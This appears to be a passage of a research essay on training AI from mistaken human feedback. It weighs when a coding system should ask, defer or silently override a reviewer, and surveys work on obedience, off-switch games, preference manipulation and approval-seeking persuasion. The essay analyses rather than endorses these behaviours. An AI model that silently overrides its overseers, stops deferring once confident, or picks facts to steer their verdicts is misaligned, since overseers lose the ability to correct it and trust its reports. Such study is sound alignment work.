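Lang and Forré suggest that a large AI model could supply the features. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, before it produces any output. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of these numbers. Sparse autoencoders, which break internal representations into parts that people can interpret, rely on this correspondence. If each of the overseer's features is such a sum, the numbers can replace the features, and nobody has to list the features by hand.

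1. An AI model reads what the overseer saw, while imitating the overseer's understanding of it. Its internal numbers take the place of the believed strengths.
2. The engineer finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum reproduces the overseer's verdicts.
3. The AI model reads the full record of what the system did, using all its abilities. These numbers take the place of the true strengths.
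4. The engineer applies the weights from the second step to the numbers from the third, and trains the system on the result.

The first step is the hardest, because the imitation has to miss what the overseer misses. If the AI model notices the hole in block D but the reviewer didn't, the second step will be ordinary RLHF, and the weight for holes will be too small.

When the overseer lacks information that nobody could work out from what they saw, the simple solution is to show the AI model only what the overseer saw, such as the log without the hidden errors, so that it can't work out the missing information either. When the overseer has the information but doesn't understand it, Lang and Forré suggest instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or training it further to do so. They doubt that this would be enough, since a model can imitate a person in its output without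 changing its internal representations. Other researchers have found that these representations can reveal whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false.

Lang and Forré also suggest using a copy of the AI model from earlier in its training, which would be less capable and might have the same blind spots as the overseer. But its blind spots might also be different. For example, an early copy could recognise a database vulnerability that a tired reviewer would miss, because it has seen the same flaw thousands of times in public code, yet fail to understand an office joke in the comments.

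The third step requires an AI model that understands the behaviour better than the overseer does. Lang and Forré give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. An overseer may care whether it is true, but a model's internal numbers can't show whether it is unless the model is capable enough to work it out.

A further danger, similar to the goodness problem, is that one of a language model's internal numbers might represent whether a human evaluator would approve of something. This number would predict the verdicts almost perfectly in the second step. It would still represent approval in the fourth step, so the system would learn to produce whatever the evaluator would approve, including what they would approve by mistake. Verdicts cannot be used to distinguish this number from a measure of what the overseer wants, because overseers approve of what they believe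 to be good. In Lang and Forré's terms, the model would cover the overseer's model but would not be complete.

Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and report no test of it. They consider imitating the overseer's beliefs its most precarious part, and recommend starting with simulated overseers, whose beliefs a researcher can set and therefore know.

### False beliefs about what the system can do

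Overseers can also see exactly what happened but be wrong about what will follow, often because they misjudge the system's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. Someone comparing recordings of the two drives can see that both went well, but whether they want the car to learn to take the cliff road depends on how reliably they expect it to stay on the road.

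An engineer can't tell how much a labeller (a person whose verdicts are used in training) minds a crash without knowing how likely the labeller thinks a crash is. The same problem arose with the doctor who overestimated every patient's risk.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs about a system's abilities change people's choices. They showed each participant 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator. In both videos of a pair, the car drove legally along the same route for the same length of time, but it drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, the car overtook a slow driver in one video and stayed behind in the other. Before choosing, one group watched a video of the car obeying the traffic laws and overtaking safely. Another group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing.

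Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of these to leave 46 in each group. People who had watched the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had watched the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person who had seen the crash would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person who had seen the safe drive about 65 per cent of the time. The group that watched nothing did not differ significantly from either of the others.

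The researchers analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence, and the attention checks also required extreme confidence. The videos may have affected how confident people felt, so the remaining groups could differ in other ways.

A video of a crash gives viewers evidence about the car, but it can also change what they want, perhaps by reminding them how frightening a crash is. To see whether beliefs had changed, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car should learn and had GPT-4 rate how safe each answer made the car sound. Answers from the crash group received lower ratings. This fits a change in beliefs, but people who have just watched a crash are likely to mention it, whatever they expect the car to do next. An engineer who wanted to attribute the cautious judgments to a belief would still have to rule out a change in how much weight participants gave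 to safety.

In a more controlled simulation, the researchers placed an agent on a 7 by 7 grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and a simulated labeller compared its paths while assuming a certain rate of random moves. When the agent moved at random half the time, training on comparisons from a labeller who knew this gave an average return of −7.4. With a labeller who assumed a rate of 10 per cent, the average return was −10.9, because the agent learned to walk close to the cliffs.

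Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one that leads to the best trained agent, given the comparisons available. In this simulation, the ideal belief wasn't always the true one. Accurate beliefs gave the best results for three of the four rates of random movement tested. But when the agent moved at random 10 per cent of the time, a labeller who wrongly assumed that it never did so produced a return of 3.1, against 1.5 for a labeller who had the rate right.

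Feedback may also depend on what people think it is for. Participants in the driving study were told that their choices would help to improve a self-driving car, so that they would think of them as lessons and not as ratings. Somebody may admire a clean overtaking manoeuvre and still choose the cautious video because they don't want the car to copy the manoeuvre. An engineer who reads this choice as a rating will conclude that the person dislikes overtaking. To interpret it correctly, the engineer has to know what the person thought the choice was for, as well as what they believed about the car.

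Dandekar and colleagues cite earlier work by Gong and Zhang that tries to infer a person's mistaken beliefs about how the world works along with their preferences. Dandekar and colleagues themselves recommend correcting the beliefs before collecting verdicts, either by telling labellers about the system's known limitations or by showing them its current behaviour at intervals during training. They add that the examples of its behaviour should be a representative sample, because a developer could leave out the failures to steer labellers towards the verdicts it wanted.

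## When a system may act on its corrected reading

Suppose a reviewer approves a patch that puts text typed by users straight into a database query, and the coding system that wrote it works out that the reviewer probably missed the danger. The system could merge the patch as approved. It could act on its corrected reading and rewrite the line before merging, without telling the reviewer. It could show the reviewer what the line does and ask again. Or it could apply a rule the reviewer accepted in advance, such as "make any query like this safe and list the changes".

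### What each response is worth

Let q be the chance that the approval rests on a real mistake, g the gain from correcting one, l the loss from overriding a real preference, and c the cost of asking. The loss might come from a rewrite that breaks a demonstration due to start in an hour. If following the approval counts as 0, then

silent correction = q × g − (1 − q) × l,

asking = q × g − c.

Asking brings the same gain as silent correction, because a mistaken reviewer changes the verdict after seeing the fact. It also avoids the loss, because a reviewer who meant the approval repeats it. With q = 0.8, g = 10, l = 20 and c = 1, silent correction is worth 8 − 4 = 4 and asking is worth 8 − 1 = 7. Changing only q gives the following values.

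| Chance of a real mistake | Silent correction | Asking | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.5 | −0.5 | Follow the approval |
| 50% | −5 | 4 | Ask |
| 80% | 4 | 7 | Ask |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.5 | Ask or correct silently |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.9 | Correct silently |

Asking is better than silent correction whenever (1 − q) × l is larger than c. But q is the system's own estimate, and it comes from a model of the reviewer that may be wrong. If the system is 99 per cent sure in cases where it is right only 60 per cent of the time, this rule leads it to correct silently, which is worth 6 − 8 = −2, while asking would have been worth 5. The reviewer's answer would also show whether the system was right, something the system may never learn after a silent correction.

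The formulas also leave out what people lose when a system overrules them, even when the system is right. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a doctor, Betty, who is confident that her patient Allan should have a dose of anaesthetic to help him sleep. Most people would expect her to defer to Allan's judgement, and would be appalled if she slipped the drug in with his other medicines. If we subtract 5 for overruling the reviewer, whatever the outcome, silent correction at q = 0.8 is worth −1, less than following an approval that is probably mistaken.

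### When seeing the fact doesn't help

The figure of 7 for asking assumes that an informed overseer updates correctly. Let u be the chance that a mistaken overseer withdraws the approval after seeing the fact, and w the chance that an overseer who had made no mistake withdraws it too, perhaps because the warning alarmed them. If a wrong withdrawal does as much harm as a wrong override, then

asking = q × u × g − (1 − q) × w × l − c.

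The earlier formula is the case where u is 1 and w is 0. If u falls to a half, asking is worth only 4 − 1 = 3, less than silent correction. Judging by the results from Liang and colleagues' shoppers and Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, u is probably high for a single dangerous line and much lower for a flaw that depends on how the parts of a large patch fit together.

A low u creates a further problem when the reviewer reads the warning and approves again. The second approval makes a mistake less likely, by an amount that depends on u. Overriding is better than following only when the chance of a mistake is above l/(g + l), which is two thirds here. If u is 0.9 and w is 0, the second approval lowers that chance from 80 per cent to 0.08/0.28, or about 29 per cent, so the system should follow the approval. If u is 0.3, the chance falls only to about 74 per cent, so overriding is still better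 by this rule, even though the reviewer approved again after seeing the fact.

If a system assumes the reviewer is too stubborn to heed a warning, asking again won't change what it does. The system can't test this assumption from the verdicts alone, because a stubborn reviewer and one who accepts the risk would both approve again. Unless there is separate evidence that the reviewer didn't understand the warning, the system should treat the second verdict as final.

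### The case for departing from orders

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that perfect obedience has a price. In their model, a person knows what they want and a robot doesn't. In each round, the person orders an action, which may not be the best one for them, and the robot either carries out the order or does something else. The orders so far are its evidence about what the person wants. For example, if somebody has ordered decaf every night for a year and tonight presses the button next to it, a coffee machine might reasonably make decaf. The robot's autonomy advantage is

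expected reward of what the robot does − expected reward of what the person ordered.

An obedient robot always has an advantage of zero, so a robot can improve on the person's orders only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot, which averages over everything the person might want given their orders so far, never has a negative advantage. Following the order is one of its options, so choosing the option with the highest expected reward can't be worse on average. Unless the person is perfectly rational, the best robot sometimes disobeys. If the person makes more errors, the robot's advantage eventually becomes larger, but it grows more slowly because the orders are weaker evidence of what the person wants.

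The robot in this model can't ask questions, so the result compares silent correction only with obedience. The result also assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. When Milli and colleagues gave simulated robots too many features, the robots obeyed more than they should have but still did better than robots that always obeyed. When the robots lacked features that the person cared about, they disobeyed too much and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. A coding system with no feature for whether outsiders can reach a program would wrongly override the reviewer who accepted a security hole for an afternoon's demonstration, and would do the same at every such demonstration.

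Milli and colleagues found a partial safeguard for a robot that acts on whichever set of preferences makes the person's orders most probable. This robot always obeys the first order it receives, unless no set of preferences could make that order the best one. It can therefore obey the first ten orders, say, and check whether it would have obeyed each one had it seen no others. If it often wouldn't have, its list of features is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check helped when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't. Misjudging how often the person makes random mistakes doesn't change what this robot does, because the misjudgment multiplies all the inferred weights by the same number.

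In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan reach a related conclusion. If a robot doesn't know whether people are choosing their actions to teach it, taking those actions literally is the safer assumption. Milli and colleagues want robots to decide intelligently when to obey in the long term, but to err on the side of obedience until then.

### Asking when the system knows more

A system that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot that can act, do nothing, or leave the decision to a person who can switch it off. The robot gains from leaving the decision to the person as long as it is uncertain enough and the person decides well enough. This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes surer, just as asking lost its advantage above 95 per cent in the table. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes the end of this process,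 when a system has learned all it can from people and no longer has a reason to defer to them. This would do little harm if the system had learned what people want, but a system with wrong assumptions about a person could become certain of the wrong preferences. Developers who want it to keep asking therefore can't rely on its uncertainty alone.

The system may also know facts that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

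| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?" and says no more, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 to them on average. A person with version 2.0 should agree, because it is worth 2 on average. Always asking therefore gives an overall average of 1. The assistant does better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person whose assistant shares their aims is better off when the assistant sometimes doesn't ask.

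If the assistant could say which code it had, the person would agree only in the two good cases, and the average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone without losing anything. But they also show that limited communication can lead the assistant to defer less often than it would with no communication. They assume that asking has no downside and that the person is rational, which makes the case for asking look stronger than it is in practice. Still, the example shows why a coding system should tell the reviewer what the line does and not just ask "Are you sure?".

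### Taking control from an irrational person

In an appendix to their paper on planners and rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann agree with Milli and colleagues that a robot serving a person's preferences shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person. But they point out that the same robot would take control away from that person.

They imagine an agent that can either leave a person alone or replace the person's policy with one that perfectly pursues a reward function the agent chooses. Suppose that over 100 steps, each worth at most 1, the person could collect 60 by their own standard but makes mistakes and collects 45. The agent can raise this to 60 by making the person pursue their own aims perfectly. An agent that counts only reward will do so, whether by drugs, propaganda or brain surgery.

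Even a perfectly rational person isn't safe. The agent could give them a new want that is very easy to satisfy and barely interferes with the old ones. After the change, the person would act as if the new want were theirs, and the agent might put a 1 per cent chance on its being a genuine preference. If it is, the result is worth 100. If it isn't, the result is worth 59.8 by the person's original standard. The expected value is

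0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8 = 60.2,

which is more than the 60 the person would have collected if left alone. No present coding assistant can rewrite a reviewer's policy like this, but a system that selects what the reviewer reads has a mild version of the same power.

To rule out such changes, Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person's reward function in terms of regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one. An agent overrides the reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their own policy leads to high regret. By this definition, getting someone addicted to a drug they would never have wanted is an override.

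Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their definition of an override has no natural starting point. If an agent could make a person perfectly rational but doesn't, the person has more regret than necessary, so that also counts as an override. A coding system would be overriding a tired reviewer just by letting them stay tired. The definition is also too narrow, because surgery that made the reviewer a perfect judge of patches would leave no regret and so wouldn't count. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

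If a developer instead compared the reviewer's regret with what it would have been had the system done nothing, a system that knew about the hole and kept quiet would pass. It seems more promising to look at how the system changes a verdict as well as at the result. Correcting a reviewer's belief leaves the verdict to the reviewer's own judgement, whereas surgery and silent rewriting bypass that judgement.

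### Rules accepted in advance

Sometimes a system can't ask. If it works overnight while the reviewer sleeps, c might be 5, and asking would be worth only 3, compared with 4 for silent correction. The system can then follow a rule that the reviewer accepted beforehand. Milli and colleagues mention the "Do What I Mean" software of around 1970, which corrected programmers' errors by guessing what they had intended. Users know that such tools make corrections, and they can usually undo them.

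A wrong correction does less harm if the reviewer can undo it. If the system lists each changed line and the reviewer can restore it in the morning, the loss from a wrong correction might fall from 20 to 2. With q at 0.8, the correction is then worth 8 − 0.4 = 7.6, slightly more than the original value of asking.

Advance rules also help with biases, where the system may have no missing fact to point out. Someone who keeps regretting furious emails could tell an assistant to hold any angry reply until morning. Telling them at midnight that the email is furious would achieve little, because they already know. But approval of a rule can also rest on mistakes. The reviewer who accepted "make any query like this safe" may not have thought about demonstrations. A rule should therefore be narrow enough for the overseer to foresee what it will do, and the overseer should be able to suspend it. A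 rule such as "do what I would want if I knew better" is too broad, since it leaves the system to work out what the overseer would want.

Developers' published instructions to their models mostly favour informing people over correcting them silently. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one the user asked about, but not necessarily fix them. If it disagrees with how the user wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns and should then try to do it the user's way. It should also avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec (2025), has models obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. An open refusal differs from a silent correction because the person knows about it and can object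 or go elsewhere. Both documents describe what the companies intend and are not evidence of how their models behave.

### Informing and persuading

A system that asks again usually chooses which facts to show, and it can get either verdict using only true statements. Suppose the reviewer's program will run on a machine with no outside connection, but the reviewer has forgotten this. If the system explains the hole without mentioning that the machine is isolated, it corrects one mistake but exploits the other, and the reviewer withdraws an approval they would have kept with both facts in mind.

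Armstrong and Mindermann contrast informative advertisements with manipulative ones and use regret to tell them apart. But a manipulative advertisement for a product that suits the buyer causes little regret. A better test is whether the reviewer would change the verdict again after seeing the relevant facts the system left out. A developer can run this test on a sample of patches by having another person show reviewers the omitted facts and counting how many change their minds.

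If training rewards the coding system when the reviewer approves the second time, it will learn to pick facts that win approval, much as Liang and colleagues' chatbot learned to exaggerate. For a related problem, *Proper value learning through indifference* proposes compensating an AI system so that it neither gains nor loses when its values change. A developer could likewise make the coding system's reward the same whichever verdict the reviewer gives. The system would then have no reason to steer the reviewer, but also no reason to choose useful facts, so the developer would need a separate rule for which facts to show.

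For code, such a rule is fairly easy to write. For every patch, the system could report what each doubtful line does, who can reach the program, and what drawbacks a safer version would have, whichever conclusion these facts support. A tester can check the report. People will still disagree somewhat about which facts are relevant, but a short list will cover most cases.

A rule for a contested moral question is much harder to write. Suppose an overseer approves an answer that supports a terminally ill man's request for help to die. She believes the law where he lives requires two doctors to agree, but it requires only one. The system should tell her, since anybody can look up the law and she may be relying on that safeguard. But the system also has true accounts of patients whose families pressured them to die, and of patients who died in pain after a doctor refused to help. Either set might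 change her verdict, and so might the order in which she reads them.

The test of omitted facts doesn't settle this case, because the two sets of accounts may lead her to opposite verdicts. People who disagree about assisted dying also disagree about which accounts are relevant. The system can't use the arithmetic for asking and overriding either, because q is the chance of a real mistake and people haven't agreed on what would count as one.

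*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI systems influence people, counts correcting a factual error with evidence as resisting distortion, and giving confident moral verdicts that the user adopts uncritically as distorting their value judgements. By this distinction, telling the overseer about the law is clearly a correction. The patients' accounts are harder to classify, because they are factual but may work mainly by changing how she feels. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, deducts eight points for making an important decision for the user or pushing hard for one option, and four for subtler steering such as biased framing. Subtle steering may deserve the larger penalty, because the overseer can argue with an open push but may not notice a slanted selection of facts.

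*Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the question of whether the individual, their community, an AI company or a democratic institution has the standing to define a person's flourishing. A system that chose the accounts most likely to improve the overseer's verdict would be giving itself that standing. It should correct her belief about the law, tell her that there are accounts on both sides, let her choose what to read, and follow the verdict she then gives. She may read only the accounts that support her existing view, but she will know that others exist.
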